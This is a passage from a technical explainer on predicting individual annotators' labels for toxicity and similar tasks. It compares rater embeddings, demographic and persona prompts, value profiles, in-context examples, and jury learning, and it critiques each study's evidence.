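An embedding saves parameters only if it is short. AART's embeddings are as long as the encoder's output, so they use as many parameters as heads do. The hypernetwork uses a similar number. Judging by the totals Ignatev and colleagues report, each rater adds about 740 parameters to a shared core of 5.3 million, which would make about 18 million here.

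Storage is a minor problem at these sizes, except in the last two rows. The main problem is too few labels. With 20 labels per rater, the dataset has 345,600 labels, and the heads have 38 parameters for each one. A head with 768 weights can fit almost any 20 answers perfectly, even answers chosen by coin flip, and it could do the same with 200. A 32-number embedding has 1.6 parameters per label, so it could usually fit 20 answers chosen by coin flip, but not 200.

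In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained a separate head for each rater on two similarly sparse datasets. One had over 2,300 raters with an average of roughly ten training labels each, and the other had over 3,500 with roughly seven. The heads reached an F1 of 0.61 for hate speech and 0.54 for toxicity. Models that used the raters' backgrounds instead did better, and Zhang and Çöltekin attribute the difference to the heads having too little data.

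### Borrowing from similar raters

With 20 labels, of which only about two are for sarcastic comments, a model of A has to borrow from other raters. One way to arrange this is to build her head from shared pieces:

wⱼ = w + Mzⱼ.

Here w is the average rater's head, zⱼ is rater j's 32-number embedding, and M is a shared matrix with 32 columns. Each column describes one way of departing from the average, such as objecting to sarcasm, and the matching number in zⱼ is how far rater j departs in that way. All 345,600 labels help determine the columns, so A's 20 labels are needed only to estimate her embedding.

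If a thousand other raters object to sarcasm, one of the 32 columns will probably represent that objection, and A's two labels can be enough to show that she shares it. If she is the only one who objects, using a column for her objection would reduce the loss far less than using it for a difference that many raters share. She labels the other 18 comments like C, D and E, so the model places her near them and treats her two objections as mistakes.

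The shrinkage formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose A's dislike of sarcasm adds 25 points to her rating of every sarcastic comment, and her leniency is already known. The model could shrink its estimate of her reaction to sarcasm toward the average of all raters, whose reactions have a variance of 0.15, or toward the average of a group of otherwise similar raters who don't mind sarcasm, whose reactions have a variance of 0.03. Occasion noise is 0.25, as before, so λ is 0.25/0.15 = 1.7 for the whole pool and 0.25/0.03 = 8.3 for the group.

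| Sarcastic comments that A has labeled | Estimate of her 25 points, pulled toward all raters | Estimate, pulled toward the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 5 |
| 18 | 23 | 17 |

Borrowing from similar raters is most accurate on average when they really are similar, but that is also when it most distorts the estimate for a rater who is an exception. If A has labeled only two sarcastic comments, borrowing from the group removes four-fifths of A's objection from the estimate. If A labels a quota of 200 comments, 18 of them sarcastic, the estimate recovers most of that objection.

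Despite this risk, some borrowing is usually better than none. Xu and Jurgens use the term partial pooling for the compromise between one model for everybody and a separate model for each person, and cite comparisons in which it performed best. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) pools more heavily by clustering raters who tend to agree and training for each cluster instead of each person. It reports better results than both majority labels and individual modeling, with fewer resources than separate models need. A rater who fits no cluster would still have to go into one, and would get the same predictions as its other members.

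Average scores can hide such losses because unusual raters are few. Mokhberian and colleagues therefore compared accuracy for the quarter of raters who agreed least with the majority to accuracy for everyone else. AART was less accurate for that quarter, but by a smaller margin than the majority-trained model: 7 percentage points rather than 14 on the offensive tweets, 12 rather than 14 on irony, and 5 rather than 20 on the toxic tweets. Some of the remaining gap may be unavoidable, since this quarter probably includes careless raters as well as dissenters.

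For a rater with no labels, the shrinkage weight is zero and the best offset is the average rater's. Embeddings can make predictions for new raters less accurate. When Deng and colleagues tested their embedding models on people absent from the training data, accuracy stayed close to that of the text-only model in most datasets, but on sentiment it fell from 43.9% to 40.8% with annotator embeddings and 37.0% with annotation embeddings. Ignatev and colleagues' hypernetwork can't make predictions for a new person because its only information about raters is their ID numbers.

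## Choosing what to tell the model about each person

A rater ID helps only with people whose labels the model has trained on. For anyone else, a team can describe the person in a language model's prompt, along with the item. The team can list the person's demographic attributes, ask the model to play a persona, summarize the person's values, or show some of the person's past labels. The table outlines a prompt of each kind for rater A, who objects to sarcasm.

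| Information | Outline of the prompt | What it could reveal about A |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | Rater: woman, 35 to 39, White, college degree. Comment: "Nice work, Einstein." Toxic or not? | A group tendency: how people with these attributes usually answer |
| Persona prompt | You are a White woman in your late thirties with a college degree. Would you call "Nice work, Einstein" toxic? | A group tendency, as the model imagines it |
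| Value profile | This rater accepts blunt criticism but finds mockery hurtful, even when it is phrased as praise. Comment: "Nice work, Einstein." Toxic or not? | Leniency and stable pattern, if the summary is right |
| Past labels | This rater's earlier answers: "Oh, brilliant plan" is toxic, "Your argument is wrong" is not toxic, and so on. Comment: "Nice work, Einstein." Toxic or not? | Leniency and stable pattern, if the examples include sarcasm |

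Only the value profile and the past labels come from A's work as a rater, so only they can show that she objects to sarcasm.

### Demographic attributes and the ecological fallacy

A short questionnaire can collect demographic attributes before a person has labeled anything, and the attributes add only a few words to each prompt. Their main risk is the ecological fallacy, which means inferring one person's view from a group average. For example, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that White raters may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but that this doesn't make it true of every White rater.

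A real difference between groups can be useless for predicting individuals' labels. Suppose women call 45% of comments toxic, men call 35% toxic, and half the raters are women. With enough labels, a statistical test would detect this difference, but gender would explain only about 1% of the variance in the labels (0.05² / (0.4 × 0.6)). Without other information, the best guess is "not toxic" for both women and men, so knowing a rater's gender wouldn't change the prediction.

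The 2023 study tested whether attributes improve a model that already has a head for each rater. It used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, about 22 each. Orlikowski and colleagues added a layer for each group, such as people aged 25 to 34, between the shared encoder and the heads. They tested age, gender, education and sexual orientation separately. As a control, they shuffled people among groups of the same sizes. For men, F1 was 68.0 with heads alone, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with the shuffled ones. For women, all three scores were between 62.2 and 62.4. No difference was statistically significant for any of the four attributes.

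The design of the model partly explains this result. The group layers are linear, so if G is the matrix for rater j's group, the log-odds are

wⱼ · (G h(x)) = (Gᵀwⱼ) · h(x),

apart from a constant. The right-hand side is just another head. Group layers therefore can't express anything that heads alone could not, and could only have helped by making the heads easier to train. Each head also still had to learn from about 17 training labels instead of starting from the group's average.

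### Attributes that work as an ID

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a more flexible model, the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3, to predict individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment. The five datasets have 2,614 raters in total. The model received the text alone or with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both.

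When the test texts were new but the raters had appeared in training, raters' attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. Llama could evidently use ID numbers given as ordinary text, unlike Deng and colleagues' BERT model.

Attributes brought almost no improvement over the text alone for raters who were absent from training. If the model had learned how older women rate politeness, for instance, it should have predicted other older women's ratings better. To find out what it had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues compared two groups of raters it had seen in training, those with a combination of attributes that nobody else in the test set shared and those with a common one. The gains were largest for people with unique combinations. Only one person in the intimacy data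 is a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with at most a high-school education, so his attributes identify him as surely as an ID would. The gains were small and inconsistent for people with common profiles, such as the 86 White women aged 50 to 59 with some college education in the sentiment data.

So four attributes can be enough to single someone out, which is a privacy problem as well as a flaw in the experiment. The test on new raters could have missed small group effects, since it had only 25 people for safety and 53 each for intimacy and offensiveness. All the raters were from the US.

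### Why some studies find a benefit

Other studies report that demographics help. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes BERT-based models, entered in the LeWiDi-2025 competition, that combine raters' attributes with text. Combining attributes improved performance across the competition's four tasks, though in some cases a single attribute worked best. The competition tests systems on the same raters whose labels they train on, and two of its datasets have only four raters each. On those two, a model can benefit from attributes just by using them to tell the raters apart.

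Zhang and Çöltekin's 2026 results look stronger. Their model turns each rater's attributes into a list of numbers, trains the list with a contrastive loss like AART's, and combines it with the text's representation. On hate speech, its F1 was 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a text-only model.

Those scores are for Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences, and most of the gap disappears with a different encoder. The two scores are 0.708 and 0.698 with BERT, and 0.710 and 0.702 with RoBERTa, a close relative. On toxicity, the gain is 0.036 with BERT and 0.032 with RoBERTa. The text-only model was trained on majority labels but tested on individual ones, so part of the gain may come from training on individual labels rather than from demographics.

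Nearly all the raters in the hate-speech test had also labeled training texts. Eight levels of education, six age bands and three genders make 144 combinations, even before adding ideology, race and sexuality. The attributes could therefore have identified many raters individually, and the study has no control with shuffled attributes to rule this out. About a third of the raters in the toxicity test were new, but the published F1 combines them with raters seen in training.

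Zhang and Çöltekin also report that raters' nearest neighbours in the learned space share their level of education about 2.6 times as often as expected by chance. They take this as evidence that education is associated with people's judgments of hate speech. But the model calculates each rater's position from the attributes alone, so people with similar attributes would tend to be close together even if their labels had nothing in common.

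The best evidence on whether demographics help comes from *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests on new raters and uses a fair baseline, the same model trained on the same individual labels without information about the rater. Adding demographic attributes clearly improved predictions of people's answers to a US opinion survey, but made little difference for hate speech or for toxicity in chatbot conversations.

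| Study | Task | Raters in the test | Baseline | Effect of demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Toxicity | familiar | a head for each rater | no significant gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Five rating tasks | familiar | text only, individual labels | gain, but smaller than from IDs |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Five rating tasks | new | text only, individual labels | almost none |
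| Zhang and Çöltekin | Hate speech | nearly all familiar | text only, majority labels | F1 up by 0.01 to 0.31, depending on the encoder |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Political opinions | new | text only, individual labels | clear gain |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Hate speech, chatbot toxicity | new | text only, individual labels | little or none |

The survey's attributes included political affiliation, which is close to being an opinion itself. Age and education are much more loosely related to whether someone minds sarcasm.

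Zhang and Çöltekin reasonably attribute the negative result of 2023 to heads with too few labels, but that objection doesn't apply to the 2025 study, which had no separate head for each rater. IDs don't always outperform attributes, however. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which adding attributes improved on a text-only model, while adding IDs made it worse. The published comparison for jury learning doesn't show which works better, because it compares the full model with group information alone.

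### Persona prompts

A persona prompt asks a language model to answer as a particular kind of person would. This takes even less work than training a model on demographic attributes, because it needs no labels. The prediction depends entirely on what the model already associates with such people, so it can easily reflect a stereotype. When Orlikowski and colleagues described raters' attributes to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 without training it on any labels, the descriptions had inconsistent effects.

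In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) used Llama 2 13B, an older model, to relabel two datasets under personas based on published descriptions of the raters. In the first dataset, three Muslims or immigrants to the UK and three researchers with a Western background had judged tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Agreement among the human raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35. Among the individual personas it ranged from 0.58 to 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's answers. The personas therefore lacked much of the disagreement that a rater model is supposed to predict. The labels from the persona of a male Muslim migrant were most similar to those of two raters from the Western group.

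The second dataset contains conversations in which users may have abused a chatbot. Seven of its eight human raters gave labels closest to those of the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia. Six of the eight personas didn't resemble any human rater. The researchers had little information when they wrote the personas and could not match each one to an actual person, so the model isn't the only cause of these failures. Newer models may also do better. But even a perfect persona prompt would give the same answer for two women of the same age and background when one objects to sarcasm and the other enjoys it.

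### Value profiles

A value profile is a short, plain-language description of what a person seems to care about when labeling. In Sorensen and colleagues' method, an encoder, which is a language model given instructions but no extra training, writes the profile from some of the person's labels. A decoder, which is a second language model, then uses the profile to calculate a probability for each possible label of a new item.

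The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the main encoder and fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B as the decoder. They trained the decoder on half the raters, using labels that the encoder had not seen, and tested it on the other half. Because the test raters were new, the decoder could not use their profiles as IDs.

To compare profiles with other descriptions, Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder for each kind and measured

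usable information = loss without rater information − loss with it.

The loss is the average cross-entropy on new labels. If it is 1.00 without information about the rater, 0.80 with examples of her labels, and 0.85 with a profile based on those examples, then the examples provide 0.20 of usable information and the profile provides 0.15. The profile therefore keeps 75% of the usable information in the examples.

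On the four largest of six datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the information that the decoder could extract from the examples. The percentage therefore depends on the decoder, and what it could extract may be much less than everything that is stable about a person. In one of the four datasets, ValuePrism, each "rater" is a value, right or duty rather than a person. Profiles contained more usable information than demographics on every dataset with demographic data except the opinion survey. Using both together generally worked best.

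Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones, assigning each person the one that best predicted their existing labels. For chatbot toxicity, two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information. One described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to potential harm, so most of what the decoder could use was probably how lenient each person was. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech, where they described more specific reactions, such as tolerance of profanity or discomfort with stereotypes, which are closer to stable patterns. On the opinion survey, the shared profiles largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the encoder had not seen anyone's political affiliation.

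Compressing labels into a profile can introduce errors. If A's only two sarcastic examples both mock religion, the encoder could write that she dislikes sarcasm or that she is protective of religion. Either description fits her labels, but they lead to different predictions for a sarcastic comment about football. Results also depend on the encoder. Profiles written by the smaller Gemma 2 models didn't improve predictions for chatbot toxicity.

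The main advantage of a profile is that A can read and correct it. For corrections to work, the predictions have to follow the profile's wording. In a test, Gemini had to match two profiles to the predictions they had produced, and was right 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. The researchers had chosen pairs of profiles with very different predictions, which made the task easier. They had not yet asked people whether the profiles represented them well. They also warn that people may not want a system to infer their values, and suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles.

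A profile requires one extra language model call per person, but every prompt after that can be short. The profile has to be rewritten if the person's standards change.

### Past labels as examples

In-context learning lets a language model pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. Sorensen and colleagues compared ways of describing a rater and found that past labels were generally the most informative. The two highest-ranked systems in the LeWiDi-2025 competition, Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, relied on past labels.

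DeMeVa, by Ignatev and colleagues, gives an existing language model ten of a rater's past labels and doesn't train it further. The team compared two ways of choosing the ten. One looks for items similar to the new one but avoids near-duplicates. It adds one example at a time, choosing the item with the highest

0.7 × similarity to the new item − 0.3 × similarity to the closest example already chosen.

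An item with a similarity of 0.9 to the new item and 0.95 to a chosen example scores 0.345. An item with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.47, so the system picks that one instead. The other method keeps the rater's label proportions. If A called 40% of the comments she rated toxic, about four of the ten examples are toxic, regardless of topic.

With GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models overall, choosing similar items or a proportional sample made little difference. The error on individual labels was 0.294 with similar items and 0.300 with proportional ones for irony, and 0.175 and 0.172 for sarcasm. Similar items should be better at revealing a stable pattern, and a proportional sample at revealing leniency. One possible reason for the small difference is that the similarity measure mostly captures topic and vocabulary. A sarcastic comment about football may count as similar to a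 sincere one about football rather than to other sarcasm.

Ignatev and colleagues found that the models reproduced some raters' habits well. One rater in the paraphrase data used the score 0 far more often than the others. The models reproduced this difference and never predicted 0 for two raters who rarely used it. They were worse at predicting disagreement about items that looked straightforward. In one exchange, someone recalls when a person could live for a day on a few small coins, and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic. The researchers present it as the kind of item on which the models wrongly predict that everyone will agree.

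*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) selects examples at random to fill a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which holds about 16 examples from the irony data or 29 from the sarcasm data. Unlike DeMeVa, it trains the model, Gemma 3 12B, in two stages. The first uses more than 40 other datasets with varied or uncertain answers to improve the model's general ability to learn from examples. The second uses the competition's training data, with only one rater's labels in each sequence, so that the model learns to predict a person's next label from their other labels. The model then calculates a probability for each possible answer.

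The table shows the error on individual labels when Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system. Lower is better.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Only one example per prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| No training on other datasets | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
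| No training on the competition data | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| Neither kind of training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

Using only one example made every score worse. Removing demographics made a significant difference only for irony, and that difference was small. Training on the competition data helped with irony and sarcasm, which have tens of thousands of training labels. It made no significant difference for paraphrase and entailment, which have about 1,500 each and only 50 test items.

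The paraphrase prompts also included the rater's ID, and the model had trained on 400 labels from each of the four raters. Even so, the error almost doubled when the prompt had only one example. With this little training data, examples in the prompt were a much better source of information about a rater than an ID.

These experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from learning about the particular rater. A model also learns from examples how people in general use the scale, particularly when it has had little training on the task. Replacing A's examples with an equal number from another rater would separate the two effects, but Sorensen and Choi didn't test this.

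Examples also take the most resources, because a team needs labels from each person and the model has to process a long prompt for every prediction. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one high-end processor to predict the 18,693 irony labels in the test, or about 4.5 seconds each, though the researchers hadn't optimized it for speed. Labels that don't fit in the prompt go unused. Each irony rater had about 120 training labels, but only 16 fit.

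For a rater like A, the choice of examples could determine whether her pattern appears in the model's input at all. Suppose she has labeled 180 comments, 18 of them sarcastic. A random sample of 29 would contain about three sarcastic comments, and a sample of ten about one. If the model could reliably find sarcastic examples whenever the new comment was sarcastic, ten examples would be plenty. Sorensen and Choi chose examples at random and leave open whether a more selective method would work better. DeMeVa's results suggest that selecting by ordinary text similarity isn't enough.

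## How jury learning turns predicted labels into a decision

A forum that can predict how each rater would label a comment still has to decide whether to keep or remove it. Jury learning makes this decision by combining the predicted labels of a panel whose makeup the developer specifies. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Jury Learning* and tested it on toxic comments. They argue that every classifier trained on majority labels already has an implicit jury, the people who labeled its training data, and that developers should choose the jury openly.

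### From a panel to a verdict

The developer fills a fixed number of seats, usually 12, by describing who should sit in each. A description can be one attribute, such as being a parent, or several, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. It can also name a particular rater in the dataset. For each new comment, the system follows four steps:

1. It draws a random rater who fits the description for each seat.
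2. It predicts the score each of these raters would give.
3. It averages the predicted scores, or takes a majority vote if the labels are yes or no.
4. It repeats this with new panels, 100 of them in the published tests, and reports the median result.

Mitchell Gordon, the lead researcher, gives a parenting forum as an example in VentureBeat's *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias*. People without children might be the wrong ones to decide which topics are acceptable there. Suppose a forum gives four seats to parents and eight to people without children, and calls a comment toxic if the verdict is above 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. For one sarcastic comment about bottle-feeding, the model's predictions average 1.4 among parents and 0.7 among the others. The expected panel average is

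(4 × 1.4 + 8 × 0.7) / 12 = 0.93.

Individual panels will average above or below this figure. If the predicted scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the panel averages have a standard deviation of 1/√12 ≈ 0.29, and about 41% of panels average more than 1. The median panel average stays close to 0.93, so the verdict is "not toxic". The system also reports how the panels split, so the developer can see that the result depends heavily on who is drawn.

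Taking the median over many panels mainly removes the randomness of which jurors are drawn. The result is close to the average of the groups' mean predictions, weighted by how many seats each group has. Rater A, who minds sarcasm more than most people who fit her description, therefore has little effect on the verdict unless the developer gives her a seat by name. Her predicted score is still visible, because the interface shows each juror's prediction next to those for the rest of the group.

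### Joining text, rater and group

Gordon and colleagues borrowed the model from recommender systems, which predict how a user will rate a film. A film service can usually rely on other people's ratings of the same film, but nobody has labeled a new comment, so the model has to use the comment's text. It combines a representation of the text from BERTweet (a language model trained on tweets), an embedding of 32 numbers for the rater, and embeddings for the groups the rater belongs to.

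The model joins these into one long list, x₀, and passes it through a Deep and Cross Network. In the standard version of this network, each layer of the "cross" part calculates

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and all raters share the learned parameters Wₗ and bₗ. The multiplication produces products of text features and rater features. One such product could be large only when the comment is sarcastic and the rater objects to sarcasm, so the model can represent a stable pattern, which a simple sum of text and rater embeddings can't. The "deep" part consists of ordinary neural network layers that can learn other combinations.

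The group embeddings draw on labels from everyone in a group, which helps with raters who have few labels. The rater's own embedding captures how she differs from her groups. Gordon and colleagues first trained the language model on another toxicity dataset, then trained all the parts together for two passes through the data. They then froze the language model, because such models overfit quickly, and trained the rest for eight more passes. The loss was the squared difference between predicted and actual scores.

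### Accuracy for individuals and panels

The dataset contains 107,620 social media comments with five labels each, from 17,280 raters who scored toxicity from 0 to 4. The raters also reported their gender, race, education, age, political affiliation, parental status and whether religion was important to them. Most labeled 20 comments, but the average is about 31, so the small fraction who labeled more must have labeled many more. If they were a tenth of the raters, they gave about 130 labels each and over 40% of the total, so the published errors probably reflect these prolific raters more than the typical one.

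Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments held out from training. The mean absolute error is the average distance between a predicted score and the rater's actual score.

| Model | Information about the rater | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate model | none | 0.90 |
| Jury learning without rater IDs | groups | 0.81 |
| Full jury learning model | groups and ID | 0.61 |

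Rater identity produced the larger improvement, though we can't tell from these figures whether the model learned how lenient each person is or something finer about their standards. The full model's error also varied less across groups. It was 0.62 for Asian raters and 0.65 for Black raters, compared with 0.83 and 1.12 for the aggregate model.

No comment had 12 labels, so the researchers used 550 comments with ten labels each and treated each comment's ten raters as a jury. They compared the average of the raters' predicted scores with the average of their actual scores. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the aggregate model. Although the raters weren't chosen to be unusual, the average still depended on which ten people were in the group.

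This is good evidence that the model can predict the average for a known set of people. It doesn't test the complete method, because the researchers did not draw random panels or compose them to a specification. Testing the complete method would require real panels of the specified makeup to label the same comments.

### Panels that moderators composed

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 content moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to find out what juries people would choose. Each moderator saw sample comments from a hypothetical social network and filled 12 jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analyzed 16 of the juries. They excluded the other two because the moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", while in the system it meant people who had described themselves as "Other".

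The implicit jury in the training data was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Thirteen moderators said they aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten said they prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

Replacing the aggregate model with jury learning and a moderator's panel changed 13.6% of classifications on average, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. The changes were concentrated on divisive comments. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% on comments whose classification stayed the same.

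The 14% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, because the juries had a different makeup from the training data and a different model made the predictions. The two models would have disagreed on some comments even with an ordinary panel. Running jury learning with a panel that matched the dataset's proportions would have been a better control. The study also can't show that the new decisions were better, since they weren't applied in any actual community.

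### Conditional and counterfactual juries

The makeup of a conditional jury depends on the comment. In Gordon and colleagues' example code, six seats stay the same and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo", or to Black raters if it contains "#blm". In another of their examples, a news-sharing site reserves four seats for the group an article is about. A conditional jury can bring in people with relevant experience, but the rule that detects the topic also determines who has a say. In the example code, a tweet with both hashtags would get the six women and no seats reserved for Black raters. A tweet on either subject without a hashtag would get no seats reserved for either group.

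A counterfactual jury is the smallest change in a panel's makeup that would reverse the verdict. If pₖ is the number of seats that group k has now, p*ₖ is its number in the new panel, and sₖ is its predicted score, the system looks for whole numbers p*ₖ that minimize

Σ (pₖ − p*ₖ)²

while keeping 12 seats in total and raising the average, Σ p*ₖsₖ / 12, above 1. For the bottle-feeding comment, the possibilities are easy to check by hand.

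| Parents | People without children | Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.93 | not toxic |
| 5 | 7 | 0.99 | not toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 1.05 | toxic |

Changing two seats reverses the verdict, so the forum can see that the decision was close and that parents' views could tip it. When there are more than two groups, using squared differences favors spreading the change across groups. Taking two seats from one group adds 4 to the total, while taking one seat from each of two groups adds only 2. The "smallest" change therefore depends partly on how the developer divides people into groups.

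The result is also more precise than the predictions justify. The original verdict was only 0.07 below the threshold, while the average error for ten-person panels was 0.27, so real panels with four parents might well have called the comment toxic. The calculation also uses a single predicted score for each group, which leaves out the differences within groups that the random panels are meant to show.

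### Who has the authority to choose

Gordon and colleagues hold that developers are responsible for deciding whose views a classifier reflects, and that an explicit decision is easier to contest than a default majority vote. Leaving the choice to whoever signs up for labeling work isn't neutral. Fleisig and colleagues point out that raters on the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young compared with the US population.

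But making the choice of jurors explicit doesn't give the developer the authority to make it. Someone who can choose the panel can often choose the verdict, and a tool that finds which two seats to change makes this easier. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could deliberately exclude a relevant group, or seat racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice that does not guarantee fair outcomes.

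*Jury Learning* proposes transparency as its main safeguard. It recommends that organizations publish the makeup of their juries and offer a public version of the interface where anyone can try other panels. People could then object to a panel, much as parties in a US court can challenge the removal of a juror on improper grounds. In the paper's news-site example, community members test different panels and agree on one. These proposals are sensible, but a platform, unlike a court, doesn't have to rule on a challenge. The comparison would hold only if someone other than the developer had the power to change the panel.

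A platform could also use the jury to avoid taking a position on policy, then blame the jury for unpopular decisions. Gordon and colleagues reply that the organization remains accountable for what its classifier does. They leave open which comments should go to a jury and how much weight the verdict should have when a human moderator disagrees.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that which people to choose depends on the task. A medical question calls for people with medical training, but when a community sets its norms, all of its members' views matter. By that standard, a forum should first collect labels from its own members. But jury learning is attractive partly because it lets a forum reuse an existing dataset, whose raters may never have visited the forum.

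### What simulated jurors represent

A simulated juror is a prediction of how someone who once labeled a few dozen comments for pay would label a new one. That person has not seen the new comment and can't ask for context, listen to other jurors or object to the label predicted for her. Gordon and colleagues say they intend only a loose comparison with legal juries, since their method borrows the group vote and the selection of jurors but not the deliberation. So the verdict is closer to an estimated opinion poll than to a jury's decision.

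*Jury Learning* also addresses the ecological fallacy. Its model predicts each annotator's label rather than a group average, and the interface shows how much people in the same group differ. The paper concedes that a single final verdict can still encourage the fallacy. The risk seems greatest when a developer reads the verdict as what "women" or "Black users" think, because the jury seats are labeled by group and the median hides most of the variation.

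Small groups make this worse. For example, only 54 raters in the test data were conservative Hispanic men. The researchers removed an average of 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because the dataset had too few people who matched them. The interface blocks such descriptions and prompts the developer to collect more data.

That rule prevents impossible panels, but the panels it allows can still be unreliable. Suppose 15 raters fit a description and the developer gives them six seats. If the 15 people's scores have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 0.26 as an estimate for the wider group. The system can draw 100 different panels, since there are 5,005 ways to choose six people from 15, but drawing more panels doesn't reduce that error. Raising a group's representation 31.5 times also multiplies the weight of each member's predicted labels, including any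 that are wrong.

Gordon and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately for each group and auditing the model with the people it is supposed to represent. They also warn that jury learning needs sensitive information, such as sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover. Removing that information from the dataset might not be enough to protect it. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, a 2024 paper, predicted some of its raters' demographics from their survey answers, and these guesses improved toxicity predictions almost as much as the true demographics did.

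Asking more members of small groups to label comments would improve the predictions, but Fleisig and colleagues caution that this can burden a minority without giving it better service in return. Simulation reduces the burden by reusing old labels, but it also gives a platform less reason to ask people what they think now.

### Errors that resampling can't remove

Taking the median of many panels limits the effect of large errors about a few raters, because most panels won't include many of them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well against systematic errors that affect most or all jurors. Suppose the model treats a sarcastic comment as literal and predicts scores that are 0.3 too low for everyone. A panel that should average 1.05 then averages 0.75, and every other panel's average is also 0.3 too low. Drawing more than 100 panels wouldn't correct this, because the same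 model predicts every juror's score.

The published errors give a rough idea of the size of this problem. If the model's errors for the ten raters on a panel were independent, averaging would reduce the individual error of 0.61 to about 0.61/√10 = 0.19. The actual panel error was 0.27. Treating the errors like standard deviations, and splitting them into a part s that all ten raters share and a part i that is independent for each, gives two equations:

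s² + i² = 0.61² and s² + i²/10 = 0.27².

Solving for the shared error gives about 0.20, which would remain even with an unlimited number of jurors. This estimate is approximate because comments with ten labels may differ from the rest. Still, it shows that the reported split between panels understates the uncertainty. If 95% of panels agree, drawing different jurors would rarely change the verdict, but the model's predictions for that comment may still be wrong.

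### A mixed replication

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the jury learning model with a newer text encoder and tested it on five datasets. Four covered chatbot safety, offensiveness, politeness and doctor-patient communication, and the fifth was the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods at predicting individual ratings, but it did much worse on the toxicity data.

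One likely reason is that only about 40% of the raters overlapped between the toxicity training and test sets, compared with 85% to 92% for the other datasets, so rater IDs were less useful. That can't be the whole explanation, because the competing models were tested on the same raters. Among them, Xu and colleagues' own model beat all the others on toxicity in every demographic group. It sends each input to a few specialized subnetworks, chosen partly by the rater's demographics.

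Researchers who propose a rival method may not tune the older one as carefully, so this result is not decisive. It also concerns individual predictions rather than panel verdicts. But it suggests that the 0.61 accuracy depends on having earlier labels from the same people, and that a developer shouldn't expect the same accuracy for newly recruited jurors.

### Sending difficult cases to human panels

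Predicted labels can also help decide when to ask real people. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) designed *Venire*, which does this for Reddit, where volunteer moderators usually decide cases alone. Earlier audits they cite found that moderators of the same community disagreed on as many as 23% of comments. Sending every case to a panel would make decisions more consistent but take too much of the volunteers' time.

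Venire predicts how each moderator on the team would rule on a comment. It adds a special token for each moderator to the start of the text, much like the method that did well in Sarumi and colleagues' comparison. If the predicted rulings are split, or if most of them differ from the decision a moderator has just entered, Venire recommends a panel, in which several moderators vote and the majority decides.

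Koshy and colleagues first simulated this with the toxicity dataset from the jury learning study. They randomly chose one of each comment's five labels as the first moderator's decision. If the comment went to a panel, they drew a second label, and a third if the first two differed. They then checked whether the outcome matched the majority of all five.

The best way to select cases for panels was to compare the moderator's first decision with the predicted share of raters who would call the comment toxic. If a moderator keeps a comment that the model expects 90% of raters to call toxic, the case gets a high priority of 0.9. With this rule, sending just over 30% of cases to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them.

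Choosing the comments with the most predicted disagreement didn't noticeably improve consistency. The chance that random votes match the majority of the five raters explains why.

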